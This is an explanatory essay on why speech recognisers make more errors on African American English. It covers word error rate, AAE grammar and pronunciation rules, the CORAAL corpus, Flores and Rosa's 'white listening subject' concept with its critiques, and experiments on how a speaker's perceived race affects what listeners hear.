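# The "white listening subject" and speech recognition errors on African American English

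## How speech recognition errors are measured, and what African American English is

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. People use it to caption videos, dictate letters and give commands to their phones. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many but not all Black Americans speak. It differs in pronunciation and grammar from Mainstream US English, the variety that American schools and media usually treat as standard. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial recognisers made more errors on Black speakers than on white ones. Mojarad and Tang (2026) write in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that a gap persists in later systems.

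That gap could come from the speech, the training data, or the position from which engineers built the machine to listen. Some AAE pronunciations may leave less in the sound for any listener to go on. Developers may also have trained their systems on too few AAE speakers, in which case more recordings should close the gap. The third explanation borrows a concept from the study of race and language, the "white listening subject", which is Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa's term for a socially dominant way of hearing that finds certain racial groups' speech deficient whatever they say. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different fixes, and choosing between them requires some knowledge of how a recogniser works, how testers score it and what AAE is.

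### From sound to text

A speech recogniser first converts the recording into numbers. In the usual procedure, described in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the software cuts the sound into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures each window's energy in 80 or 128 frequency bands. An average word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, so it spans roughly 25 windows.

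In the older design, three components turn the slices into words: an acoustic model, a language model and a decoder, as *Large Language Model Guided Decoding for Self-Supervised Speech Recognition* (2025) sets out. The acoustic model links sound to words. Given a candidate string of words W, it estimates how probable the recorded sound X would be if someone had said W. The language model, which developers train on large collections of text, estimates how probable W is as a piece of English before any sound comes in. The decoder then searches for the string with the highest product of the two:

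best W = the W that maximises P(X | W) × P(W)

When a speaker pronounces "test" as "tes", the shortened form has 21 neighbours, words that differ from it by a single sound, including "guess" and "ten" (Mojarad and Tang, 2025, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*). The acoustic model may therefore give several words similar scores. If the preceding words were "she passed the", the language model will strongly favour "test", which prevents the error. But a language model can also cause errors. In edited prose, "he" almost never comes directly before "a pastor", so a model trained on such prose gives "he a pastor" a low probability. This makes the system more likely to transcribe "he is a pastor", even when there is no "is" in the recording.

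Most current systems combine these jobs in one neural network. OpenAI's Whisper is a well-known example. One half of it, the encoder, compresses 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 vectors (lists of numbers that represent the sound). The other half, the decoder, produces the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of each token depends on the audio and on all the tokens before it:

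p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Jurafsky and Martin call this decoder "essentially a conditional language model". It therefore still models which words tend to follow which, but it now learns this largely from the transcripts in the training data, and engineers cannot remove it as a separate part. Training strengthens this dependence on the transcripts by treating whatever the transcribers wrote as the target. For each token of a human transcript, the network incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token.

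Other systems, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, first learn from untranscribed audio by predicting masked stretches of it. Developers then fine-tune these systems, or train them further, on a smaller set of transcribed recordings. Some of the newest systems join a speech encoder to a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) names Qwen3-ASR and Omnilingual-ASR as examples. Engineers can also add an outside language model to a combined system to rescore the most likely transcripts, so some of the old division of labour remains.

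### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, testers compare its output with a reference transcript, which a person has made from the same recording. A program lines up the two texts in the way that needs the fewest corrections, a method that Kensho's *Word Error Rate primer* traces to the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein. It then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides their sum by the number of words in the reference (N):

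WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference is "they just told me the best idea" and the output is "they just tell me the idea".

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | they | just | told | me | the | best | idea |
| Output | they | just | tell | me | the | (none) | idea |
| Error | | | substitution | | | deletion | |

There is one substitution and one deletion in seven words, so the word error rate (WER) is 2/7, or about 0.29. If the output had begun with a stray "so", that insertion would have raised the WER to 3/7, or about 0.43. The number of insertions has no upper limit, so a very bad transcript can score above 1.

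The formula gives every word the same weight. Writing "tell" for "told" changes the time of the event, and losing "best" removes the speaker's opinion, but each counts as one error, the same as a missed "um". The rate also depends heavily on the kind of recording. Jurafsky and Martin note that read speech is easier to recognise than conversation, speech in a quiet room easier than speech on a noisy street, and a variety the system was trained on easier than an unfamiliar one. Comparing a WER from interviews with one from audiobooks is therefore not very informative, and comparing two groups of speakers requires similar recordings. The calculation also assumes that the reference transcript is correct, which is disputed for AAE.

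### A variety with rules

Writers also call AAE African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL), though they do not always use these terms for the same group of speakers. *What is African American Language?*, from the University of Oregon's Online Resources for African American Language (ORAAL) project, describes a continuum of speech in which not every speaker uses every feature. Scholars have long debated the origins of AAE. According to ORAAL, most agree that its present form developed mainly in the twentieth century, through the Great Migration of Black Americans and their segregation in large cities.

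That history left AAE with a core of patterns shared across the country, along with local differences. Some speakers in southwest Louisiana use patterns from Louisiana Creole that do not occur in AAE elsewhere, according to *African American English*, a chapter in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures (APiCS). ORAAL's *How does AAL vary?* reports that the pronunciation "bof" for "both" is more common on the eastern seaboard than inland. Early research concentrated on urban, working-class Black men, but *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found rich variation by gender, region and age.

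Linguists call African American English rule-governed because one can specify where its forms do and do not occur. Many of the rules are also probabilistic, meaning they state where a form may appear and what makes it more likely, but don't require it every time. Most English speakers, however, think the variety is ordinary English plus slang and a lot of grammatical errors, according to the essay *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*.

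Consonant cluster reduction is the dropping of the last consonant from a group at the end of a word, as in "tes" for "test". According to APiCS, the two consonants must agree in voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate), so the "st" of "test" and the "nd" of "wind" can be reduced, but the "nt" of "went", which mixes a voiced sound with a voiceless one, cannot. Speakers reduce a cluster more often before a consonant than before a vowel, and they tend to keep a final consonant that marks the past tense, as in "guessed". Some speakers even add an extra syllable to make "contest" plural, as in "dresses", as though the word ended in "s". Mojarad and Tang stress that other varieties of English also reduce clusters, at different rates.

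The null copula is the omission of "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor". It occurs only in the present tense, so "he was a pastor" keeps its verb. In the classic analysis, from the linguist William Labov's *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula* (1969), AAE speakers can drop the verb only where speakers of Mainstream US English can contract it. "He is a pastor" contracts to "he's a pastor", so AAE allows "he a pastor". The answer "yes, he is" does not contract to "yes, he's", so AAE speakers keep the "is" there too. The rule is a good approximation but has known exceptions. For example, teaching slides from CSLI Publications (2003) give "How old you think his baby" as a possible AAE sentence, although the missing "is" could not have contracted.

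Habitual "be" looks like a mistake for "is" to people who do not know it, but it marks an event or state that recurs. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, though she may be silent at the moment. Mainstream US English needs an adverb such as "usually" to express this. Habitual "be" never changes its form, and it cannot describe a permanent state. APiCS gives the example "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", which speakers accept as a statement about where churches usually put them. They reject the same sentence about one particular pool, because its position is permanent. Another APiCS page, *Uses of the habitual marker*, has the example "She be telling people she eight", which combines two of these features. The telling is repeated, so it takes "be", while her supposed age is a plain present-tense fact, and there the verb is omitted.

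### Race and dialect are different variables

ORAAL points out that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. Some speakers grow up with it as their native variety, while others learn it as a second variety or use it only with people close to them. Use of AAE also varies with social class, but community leaders sometimes use more AAE features than their status would predict.

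A person's speech also changes from one setting to the next. Linguists call this style shifting, and speakers of every language do it. ORAAL cites Foxy Boston, an African American teenager who used more AAE features with an African American interviewer than with a white one. Speakers also tend to use fewer AAE features in interviews than in relaxed conversation.

A test that compares recognition errors for Black and white speakers measures a difference by race. To measure a difference by dialect, researchers have to count the AAE features in what each person said. Race and dialect are closely linked in most samples, so researchers can't tell from a gap between racial groups which of the two is responsible. They can learn more from speakers for whom the usual link doesn't hold, such as a Black newsreader who uses no AAE features on air, or a white speaker who grew up using many.

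### The recordings behind most of the tests

Researchers who test ASR on AAE mostly turn to the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). Kendall and Farrington (2023), in *The Corpus of Regional African American Language*, present it as the first public corpus of the variety, with more than 220 interviews and speakers born between 1888 and 2005. Mojarad and Tang put its length at about 159.5 hours. These are sociolinguistic interviews, long conversations about subjects such as family, school, work and the neighbourhood, which linguists use to get people talking naturally. Researchers may download everything free of charge. The current version has eight components, which ORAAL describes one by one:

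| Place | Recorded | Main speakers | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 1966 | 40 | Detroit Dialect Study |
| Washington, DC | 1968–1969 | 68 | Ralph Fasold's study of the city |
| Princeville, North Carolina | 2003–2004 | 16 | North Carolina Language and Life Project |
| Lower East Side, New York | 2008–2009 | 10 | Kara Becker's dissertation |
| Washington, DC | 2015–2017 | 48 | Made for CORAAL |
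| Rochester, New York | 2016–2017 | 14 | Sharese King's dissertation |
| Atlanta | 2017–2018 | 13 | Made for CORAAL |
| Valdosta, Georgia | 2017–2019 | 12 | Made for CORAAL |

More than half of these speakers are from Washington, and nearly half come from the two 1960s collections. The older Washington interviews were originally recorded on reel-to-reel tape. Of their 68 speakers, 38 were between 12 and 19, because Fasold was especially interested in teenagers. The collections also differ in how well speakers knew their interviewers. In Valdosta, most speakers already knew the interviewer well, which may have led them to speak in a more relaxed style.

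Kendall and Farrington (2018), in *CORAAL User Guide*, explain that transcribers wrote grammatical features as the speaker produced them but used standard spelling for most features of pronunciation. The transcribers wrote "test" when a speaker said "tes", but left the verb in "so she run over to her bag" without the "-s". Where they could not tell a reduced consonant cluster from an unmarked verb, as in "the boy named Bill", they wrote the standard form. This convention directly affects WER. If a recogniser outputs "he is a pastor" for "he a pastor", it has inserted one word into a three-word reference, which gives a WER of 0.33. Each transcript went through three rounds of work, though Kendall and Farrington (2022), in *The Open Handbook of Linguistic Data Management*, do not believe that transcription can yield a single correct result.

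CORAAL contains no matching set of interviews with white speakers. To compare error rates by race, researchers have to use a second collection, which other people recorded in different towns with different equipment.

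## What "white listening subject" means

Flores and Rosa developed their concept to describe American schools, not software. They took the phrase "listening subject" from the anthropologist Miyako Inoue, who studied the many complaints about schoolgirls' speech that male intellectuals published in the Japanese press from about 1887 until the First World War. In *The Listening Subject of Japanese Modernity and His Auditory Double* (2003), Inoue reports that these men objected to verb endings such as "teyo", "noyo" and "dawa", and found the girls' speech fast, vulgar and low class.

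Inoue's "listening subject" is the position from which these men heard the girls. In *Vicarious language* (2006), Inoue disputes a common belief in Japan that "women's language" is an ancient tradition. As Flores and Rosa summarise her argument, the category came from expectations about how women ought to speak, at a time when Japan was modernising and people worried about Western influence on gender roles. On this view, explaining where "women's language" came from requires studying the people who were listening as well as how women actually spoke.

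Flores and Rosa (2015), in *Undoing Appropriateness*, applied this idea to race. They started from the "white gaze", an existing term for judging other communities by white norms, and added a white "mouth" and white "ears". The mouth is the white speaking subject, an idealised speaker of the standard language whom schools tell pupils to imitate. The ears are the white listening subject, which hears the speech of racialised people (those whom a society sorts into a subordinate racial group) as deviant because of who they are. Flores and Rosa call the beliefs behind this perception "raciolinguistic ideologies".

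In their article, Flores and Rosa argued against educators who considered AAE a legitimate variety, appropriate at home, and wanted pupils to add Standard English for school. Flores and Rosa shared the educators' respect for AAE but thought this approach left out the listener.

Two later articles widened the theory. Rosa and Flores (2017), in *Unsettling race and language*, asked how race and language came to seem naturally linked, so that people expect speakers of a given race to talk a certain way, and traced this link to European colonialism. Rosa and Flores (2023), in *Rethinking Language Barriers & Social Justice from a Raciolinguistic Perspective*, distinguished it from prejudice against working-class speech. Across these works, the theory makes three claims that a reader can accept or reject separately: who listens, what they hear, and what would change it.

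### A position that anyone can occupy

The term "white listening subject" refers to "an ideological position and mode of perception" rather than an individual, so a listener's race does not determine whether they listen from that position. For example, a Black teacher can judge pupils from it, and white teachers can learn not to.

Flores and Rosa discuss a dispute in which people of several races held similar assumptions. In the mid-1990s, the school board of Oakland, California, declared AAE, which it called Ebonics, a language distinct from English. Many white Americans considered this an attack on American culture, while many African Americans thought it misguided at best. According to Flores and Rosa, both supporters and opponents treated Standard English as an objective category that gives access to society.

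Institutions can also act as white listening subjects. Flores and Rosa describe a New York student, given the pseudonym Tamara, who was born in the Bronx to Mexican parents. She had failed the state's English proficiency exam throughout her schooling, so she was still officially an English learner in her second year of high school. Yet she gave a research interview entirely in English, explaining how she chose between English and Spanish depending on whom she was talking to. Flores and Rosa conclude that the exam operates as a form of the white listening subject.

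A defender of the exam could answer that it measures academic English, which a conversation does not show. Flores and Rosa reply that home and school language overlap more than this suggests, since Tamara's Spanish class had helped her prepare a speech for church. That is a reasonable point about her Spanish, but it is weak evidence about whether the exam measured her English correctly. The example also stretches the concept because, unlike a teacher who can see a pupil and react to her race, an exam can only apply the norms its designers built into it.

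### Standard forms heard as mistakes

The second claim is that listeners in this position hear racialised speakers as deficient even when those speakers use standard forms. Flores and Rosa introduce the listener's role through accents. Everyone has an accent, in the sense of a typical way of using language, but listeners notice only some accents and treat others as the absence of one. Measuring people's vowels would therefore not explain why one group is said to "have an accent" and another is not. This shows that whether someone seems to have an accent depends partly on the listener, though not necessarily on race. A white Scot's accent is noticeable in Texas, for example, because it is unfamiliar there.

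The main evidence about Black pupils concerns the label "Standard English learner", which schools apply to pupils who already speak English but who, in the school's view, need to learn the standard variety. Flores and Rosa cite the linguist H. Samy Alim's interview with a teacher at a mostly African American high school in the San Francisco Bay Area. She told him that one of her few goals for the year was to get the pupils to stop saying "he was, she was". Both phrases are standard. Alim suggested that she meant "they was", which is a regular construction in AAE, and she agreed. But she then complained that pupils thought phrases like "she was" were correct, and added that "everything" was "just 'was'".

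Flores and Rosa conclude that the teacher heard standard phrases as errors because Black pupils said them. She may instead have explained herself badly. "Everything just 'was'" fairly describes a pattern in which "was" follows every subject, including "they", and she may have been listing parts of that pattern. She was also talking about her pupils in general, not reacting to a particular sentence, and nobody asked her to judge the same phrase from a white pupil. Fordham University's *Language is Not the Problem, Racism is the Problem*, a plain-language account of the argument, goes further and states that such pupils used Standard English all the time, inside and outside class. If they did, the teacher's complaint is much harder to defend, but her quoted remarks alone do not show that they did.

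The case of Estela, a Mexican American doctoral student of Spanish literature, is stronger. Some of her professors called her Spanish "limited" and questioned her admission to the programme. When researchers asked what was wrong with it, the professors could give few details, and most agreed that her written work was quite competent. They still ranked her below English speakers who had learned Spanish as a second language. This case includes a comparison with other students, and the criticism is vague, as one would expect if the professors were reacting to something besides her grammar. However, they may have been reacting to a regional variety of Spanish that they considered inferior. Flores and Rosa say that Spanish departments favour European and Latin American varieties. In that case, the professors would have been responding to something in her speech, even if the ranking of varieties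 has a racial history.

Flores and Rosa make a stronger and a weaker version of this claim. In some places they write that stigma is unrelated to what speakers objectively do with language, which would mean that pronunciation and grammar hardly matter. Elsewhere they write that the white listening subject "often" hears deviance in standard speech, or that pupils "can still" seem nonstandard when they use standard forms. On this weaker version, race and the speaker's pronunciation and grammar all affect what listeners hear. The examples support the weaker version better, since none of them shows that a speaker's linguistic forms make no difference.

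### Why the listening has to change

The third claim is that teaching a person to speak differently will do little if listeners hear deficiency whatever that person says, so the listening must change instead.

Flores and Rosa direct this argument against the educator Lisa Delpit, who wanted schools to teach speakers of AAE the "codes of power", meaning the ways of talking, writing and behaving that powerful institutions reward. Delpit wanted pupils to keep AAE, and thought teachers should affirm it and explain that the codes were arbitrary. But she also thought that people acquire power more easily when someone tells them the rules. Flores and Rosa answer that racialised people can still face exclusion when they follow these rules, even though mainstream institutions can welcome white people who break them.

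These positions conflict less than they seem to. Delpit was mainly concerned with what would help a particular child get through school and into work. Flores and Rosa explicitly set aside whether individuals should learn standard forms as a way of coping, and ask whether teaching those forms reduces racial inequality overall. The lessons could help one pupil get a job and leave the hierarchy unchanged. How little they achieve also depends on which version of the second claim is true. If listeners respond to both race and grammar, changing the grammar removes only part of the penalty.

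For Flores and Rosa, "changing the listening" means dismantling the racial hierarchies that produce the white listening subject, not just asking teachers to be open-minded. They concede that no approach to language teaching can do this alone. Their suggestions for the classroom are more modest. For instance, teachers could stop treating pupils' difficulties as gaps in their language and teach about the conflict between different ways of speaking.

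In 2023 Rosa and Flores made the same argument about an app, reported on by CNN, that changes a speaker's accent in real time, so that a call-centre worker in the Philippines could sound more like someone from Kansas. They objected that the app treats a problem of economic and racial power as a mismatch between accents. Customers no longer hear an unfamiliar accent, but the app does little to improve the workers' position.

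### Three neighbouring concepts

Linguistic profiling, a term associated with the linguist John Baugh, means inferring a person's race from their voice and treating them accordingly. For example, a landlord might decide that a caller is Black and tell her that the flat is taken. The white listening subject usually works in the opposite direction, with the listener's beliefs about a speaker's race affecting how the speaker sounds to them. A Black caller whose voice gives no clue to her race escapes profiling on the telephone, but according to Flores and Rosa, she may still sound deficient to someone who meets her in person. The two can also combine, when a listener infers race from the first few words and hears the rest differently. Wolfram, Charity Hudley and Valdés (2023) brought Baugh, Rosa and Flores together as contributors to one journal issue, *Language & Social Justice in the United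 States*.

Standard language ideology is closer to Flores and Rosa's concept. The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green used the term for a bias towards an idealised, uniform way of speaking. Schools, courts and the media promote this way of speaking, which resembles that of the upper middle class. The bias affects white speakers too. Rosa and Flores (2023) use Eliza Doolittle, the Cockney flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, to distinguish it from raciolinguistic ideologies. People look down on Eliza because they think she speaks a legitimate language incorrectly, and a professor can teach her to pass as a duchess. Raciolinguistic ideologies treat a whole group as having no legitimate language, so a member of that group can't escape this judgement by taking lessons.

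Rosa and Flores find this difference in screening tests from the Los Angeles school district. To identify pupils for extra teaching in mainstream English, the district had separate lists of "African American", "Hawaiian American" and "Mexican American" linguistic features, each with about twenty example sentences. It had no list for working-class white pupils, who may also use nonstandard grammar. The tests are good evidence that the district looked for nonstandard English in some racial groups and not in others. But they list real features of speech, so they do not show that anyone mistook standard sentences for nonstandard ones.

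Statistical bias is a different sort of concept, because it requires no ideology and no listener. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value in the same direction on average:

bias = average estimate − true value

If an examiner gives Black pupils' essays 60 points on average, and the essays deserve 65, the bias is −5, whether the cause is racism, a badly designed marking scheme or too little experience with a certain style of essay. In machine learning, people also use "bias" more loosely for any systematic difference in errors between groups, which can arise just because one group is rare in the training data. Both uses require a correct answer to measure errors against. Flores and Rosa would question who decided the essays deserved 65, since they think standards of correctness already reflect the white listening subject.

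The concepts lead to different expectations when race and dialect come apart:

| Concept | A Black speaker of Mainstream US English | A white speaker who uses many AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic profiling | Escapes on the telephone if the voice gives no clue to race | May face discrimination from listeners who assume the speaker is Black |
| Standard language ideology | Sounds correct | Sounds incorrect |
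| Bias from too little AAE in the training data | Gets few extra errors | Gets many extra errors |
| White listening subject | May sound deficient to listeners who know the speaker's race | Gets a milder judgement than a Black speaker using the same forms |

### Whether anyone can test the concept

A sceptic may ask what observation would count against the theory. A listener who criticises a Black speaker's grammar seems to confirm it, but so can a listener who praises the same speaker as surprisingly articulate. Flores and Rosa make the question harder to answer by calling it futile to look for the specific practices that make up Standard English, which they regard as a cultural emblem. Yet their argument about the teacher works only if "he was" really is standard, so they need an independent way to recognise standard forms. They partly acknowledge this by writing that such forms "seem to"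 correspond to Standard English.

Rosa also distrusts research that treats observation as neutral. In Bean's interview with him, *Raciolinguistic Ideologies and Decolonizing Anthropology*, he argued that signs "aren't just there" for a researcher to observe. One of his examples was Trayvon Martin, the unarmed Black teenager whom George Zimmerman killed in Florida. Martin was carrying sweets and a can of iced tea, which Rosa says Zimmerman perceived as a weapon and drug paraphernalia. Rosa's point is that race can change what an observer takes an object to be. Similarly, researchers' own descriptions of speech as "standard" or "nonstandard" may not be neutral. But the theory also claims that two people can use the same words and get different reactions, which is hard to show if no description of a sign can be trusted.

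The second claim can still be tested without a definition of Standard English. A researcher can play the same recording to two groups of listeners, leading one group to believe that the speaker is Black and the other that the speaker is white. Because the sound is identical, any consistent difference in what the groups hear must come from their beliefs about the speaker. If there is no difference, the claim is wrong for those listeners. Rosa and Flores write that the same words seem inferior from Black speakers and "cool" from white ones, which can be tested this way, and researchers have run such experiments. The third claim can be tested by comparing the effects of training speakers with the effects of training listeners. The first claim is mostly a definition, so the question is whether it is useful.

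### Whether it denies real differences between varieties

Locating deficiency in the listener's perception might suggest that AAE and Mainstream US English do not really differ. Jim Cummins, an education researcher whose work Flores and Rosa criticise, has raised a related worry about translanguaging, an approach that questions the boundaries between the languages a bilingual person uses. Cummins (2021) argues that its stronger versions have picked up "extraneous conceptual baggage", including the claim that languages are inventions and do not exist as separate, countable things. He thinks such claims make the rest of the approach less credible. Cummins was not criticising the concept of the white listening subject, but Rosa and Flores also reject the idea that named languages have discrete boundaries.

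Flores and Rosa describe AAE as a legitimate variety with systematic patterns, and identify "they was" as one of its constructions. In the interview with Bean, Rosa said earlier work on the rules of AAE was important for its time, but he wanted researchers to move on to the role of race in defining languages. Languages with fuzzy boundaries can still differ in ways linguists can count, as the rules for the null copula show.

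The objection succeeds against the strongest statements in the 2015 article, such as the claim that people count as speakers of a prestige variety because of how others hear them and not because of what they do with language. A full explanation has to include both. Cummins came close to this middle position in *Teaching Minoritized Students* (2017). He defended programmes that build on pupils' home languages and proposed renaming their goal "active bilingualism", but he also accepted that such programmes must explicitly challenge raciolinguistic ideologies to claim empirical legitimacy.

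### Whether "white" is the right word

In *Why this text?* (2023), Cécile Vigouroux, a linguist who works on Africa, questions how widely the theory applies, arguing that Flores and Rosa generalise from settler colonies in the Americas, especially the United States. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, she writes, colonial governments divided Africans into ethnic groups, and the worst discrimination today is between Africans. Her examples include violence against African migrants in South Africa and the exclusion of northerners in Côte d'Ivoire. Only about 20 to 30 per cent of people in the region speak a colonial language such as English or French, so the standard form of that language has less influence on daily life. She also thinks the theory needs a better account of capitalism and of who profits from racial divisions.

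Flores and Rosa warned against treating American racial categories as universal, and Ndhlovu (2023) quotes the warning with approval in *Troubling sociolinguistics practice and the coloniality of universalism*. Vigouroux acknowledges the warning but thinks it is contradicted by Flores and Rosa's premise that language and race are always inseparable. Cushing (2023), in *A raciolinguistic perspective from the United Kingdom*, gives an example of the theory being useful outside the United States. He argues that judgements about language are central to racism in Britain, whose empire and slave trade helped to create the distinction between white and non-white people.

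Vigouroux's criticism seems right about the theory as a general account of language and inequality. The criticism is much weaker against the theory's use for AAE, and she says it does not undermine accounts of racial discrimination in the places where the theory began. In those places, "white" identifies the group whose speech became the norm. The word's practical disadvantage is that many readers will take it to mean that the listener is white, however often Flores and Rosa explain that they mean a position.

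### Whether it says enough about anti-Blackness

Flores and Rosa grouped Black speakers of AAE with Latino pupils whom schools label as learners of English or Spanish. Researchers had treated these groups separately, but Rosa told Bean that he and Flores wanted to show that the groups shared a position as outsiders. However, grouping them may hide what is particular to prejudice against Black people.

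Pannell (2023), in *Plays with words*, accepts the idea of the white listening subject but argues that Blackness needs its own account, rooted in slavery. He writes that European colonisers heard Africans' speech as noise, which he calls "Black sound", rather than as foreign languages spoken badly. He cites "Hottentot", a colonial name for a southern African people that scholars have traced to Dutch words for stammering and stuttering. Pannell builds on the education researcher Sung's work on anti-Black language ideologies, but considers it too focused on the limits placed on Black life. He also wants to include what Black speakers have created in response, such as signifying, a tradition of indirect and playful speech.

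Rosa and Flores's 2023 essay partly addresses this criticism. It describes anti-Blackness and settler colonialism as foundations of American society, and argues that one cannot understand the treatment of Latino pupils without them. Part of the remaining disagreement is whether a shared mechanism or a separate history explains more. Evidence from listeners could help test for a shared mechanism, but a study that includes only Black and white speakers cannot show whether Black speakers face something different from what other racialised groups face.

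## Does a speaker's race change what human listeners hear?

Experiments that pair the same recording with different photographs or labels can test Flores and Rosa's claim that racialised speakers may sound deficient even when they speak standard English. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 1992, though more often with Asian faces than Black ones.

In some experiments, listeners type what they heard and researchers count the correct words. In others, listeners rate something, such as how strong the speaker's accent is. The results can differ, since a listener may understand every word and still rate the accent as strong. Transcription experiments often add background noise because most people would get nearly every word of clear speech right, so the photograph could have little effect on their scores.

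### The same voice with an Asian face

In Rubin's *Nonlanguage factors affecting undergraduates' judgments* (1992), American students listened to a lecture recorded by a native speaker of English and saw a photograph of either a white woman or an Asian woman. Those who saw the Asian woman understood less, although they all heard the same recording. Rubin's later review, *Prejudice in Accent Perception*, calls this "reverse linguistic stereotyping", because listeners start from a belief about the speaker's group and then hear an accent.

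*American Listeners' Recognition of Sentences Unaffected by Racial and Ethnic Primes* (McLaughlin and Van Engen, 2023) reports a similar result from Babel and Russell's (2015) study in Vancouver. Listeners transcribed Canadian English less accurately when they saw pictures of the Chinese Canadian speakers than when they saw only a cross on the screen. Pictures of white Canadian speakers did not lower their accuracy.

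The effect may depend on where the listeners live. In *Does race impact speech perception?*, Kutlu, Tiv and colleagues (2022) tested 25 students in Gainesville, Florida, and 25 in Montreal. The students typed out sentences in American, British and Indian English, each paired with the face of a white or a South Asian woman. The table gives the average share of content words they got right.

| Variety | Gainesville, white face | Gainesville, South Asian face | Montreal, white face | Montreal, South Asian face |
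|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 98% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| British English | 98% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Indian English | 96% | 83% | 98% | 97% |

In Gainesville, the South Asian face barely affected how well students understood American English, but it raised their average rating of the accent from 2.0 to 3.5 on a nine-point scale. In Montreal, the ratings were 2.4 with the white face and 2.2 with the South Asian one. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that faces predict speech less reliably in Montreal, where public attitudes to bilingualism are also more favourable. The experiment had too few students in each city to show which of the many differences between the cities matters, but it does suggest that the influence of a face on what people hear can be learned.

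### Bias or expectation

*Language Experience Influences Sociolinguistic Development* (Ritsema, Workye and Weatherhead, 2024) describes researchers' two main explanations for these results. On the bias account, seeing someone as a non-native speaker activates stereotypes, so the listener makes less effort and understands less. On the expectation account, listeners remember speech together with information about the people who produced it. A face then brings to mind the pronunciations they associate with people who look similar, which helps comprehension if the voice matches and may hinder it if it does not.

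| What listeners see and hear | Bias account | Expectation account |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream speech with a minority face | They understand less than with a white face | They understand less, if they expected a different accent |
| Accented speech with a face that fits the accent | They understand less than with a white face | They understand more than with a white face |

Rubin's result fits both accounts, so researchers have to use accented speech to distinguish them. McGowan (2015) played American listeners Mandarin-accented English against a background of other voices. Listeners who saw an East Asian face transcribed the speech about 7 per cent more accurately than those who saw a white face, as the expectation account predicts and contrary to the bias account. Scores for listeners who saw a silhouette did not differ significantly from those for either face, so it is unclear whether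 the East Asian face helped listeners or the white face misled them.

Ritsema and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 280 white listeners and found no such advantage. Half spoke only English and half were bilingual in English and Norwegian. The English-only group got 64.4 per cent of the words right with the East Asian face and 63.6 per cent with the white one, and the bilinguals' two scores were almost identical. The sample gave the experiment a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about the size McGowan found. The results may differ because McGowan told listeners about the speaker's language background, while Ritsema and colleagues showed them only a face.

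Some of the evidence favours bias. Among Ritsema and colleagues' bilinguals, those with more negative attitudes towards non-native speakers transcribed less accurately, but only when they saw the East Asian face. The Gainesville results for Indian English are even harder to explain by expectation. A South Asian face fits that accent, so it should have helped, yet accuracy fell by 13 percentage points. Perhaps the students had heard too little Indian English for the face to give them useful expectations, but that would not explain why they did so much worse.

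Other evidence points towards expectation. *Adaptation to Social-Linguistic Associations in Audio-Visual Speech* describes an experiment with 11-month-old babies in Vancouver who were learning English. They looked longer at Asian faces than at white ones when they heard Cantonese, but looked at both equally when they heard English. Presumably they had simply noticed who speaks which language around them. In a German experiment by Hanulíková (2021), which McLaughlin and Van Engen summarise, an East Asian face helped teenagers and older adults, but not younger adults, understand Korean-accented German. Faces had no effect on how well anyone understood native German accents.

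Flores and Rosa could accept much of the expectation account, since they think racism produces the habit of expecting each race to talk a certain way. A Black speaker of Mainstream US English who is misheard because listeners expected AAE is still harmed because of her race. But a listener can expect an accent without thinking it inferior. The accounts also differ about what would help. Meeting many Black people who speak in different ways should correct a listener's false expectation, but it may teach little to a listener who isn't trying to understand.

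### Black faces and mainstream speech

Results for Asian faces may not carry over to Black speakers. McLaughlin and Van Engen cite research showing that Americans tend to stereotype Asian and Latino people as culturally foreign, and Black people less so. A Black face might have no effect if listeners mainly expect foreign accents, but it could make mainstream speech harder to follow if they expect AAE.

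To find out, McLaughlin and Van Engen analysed results from 101 of the white students they recruited at an American university. Each student listened to 60 sentences, recorded by native speakers of standard American English and mixed with loud noise, and typed what they heard. With each sentence, the student saw a Black, East Asian, Latino or white face, or a blurred silhouette. The computer paired faces and recordings at random, matching only for sex, so that no group of faces got the harder recordings.

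The type of face made no detectable difference to accuracy, although McLaughlin and Van Engen had expected the East Asian faces to lower it, as they had in Vancouver. Adding the type of face to their statistical model did not significantly improve its predictions (p = 0.55, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large more than half the time).

This is the most direct test of Flores and Rosa's claim for Black speakers of the mainstream variety, and the claim failed, at least for recognising words. There are reasons not to treat the question as closed. McLaughlin and Van Engen point out that the noise may have hidden how standard the voices were, making any mismatch with the face less obvious. Their scoring also accepted "kick" for "kicked" and "cat" for "cats", so listeners would have lost no marks if seeing a Black face made them expect AAE and miss the "-ed",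 which is a plausible error. They also didn't ask the students whether the speakers sounded educated or correct, which is closer to what the teachers and professors in Flores and Rosa's examples were judging.

### When the speech contains AAE features

Listeners seem to know something about which speech features go with which speakers. Staum Casasanto (2008) studied consonant cluster reduction, which can make "mast" sound like "mass", and found that listeners associated the shorter forms more strongly with Black faces. Listeners also used the face to interpret ambiguous words. When they saw a Black face, they responded faster to a continuation that fitted the word with a dropped consonant. In this study, knowing or guessing the speaker's race helped listeners understand.

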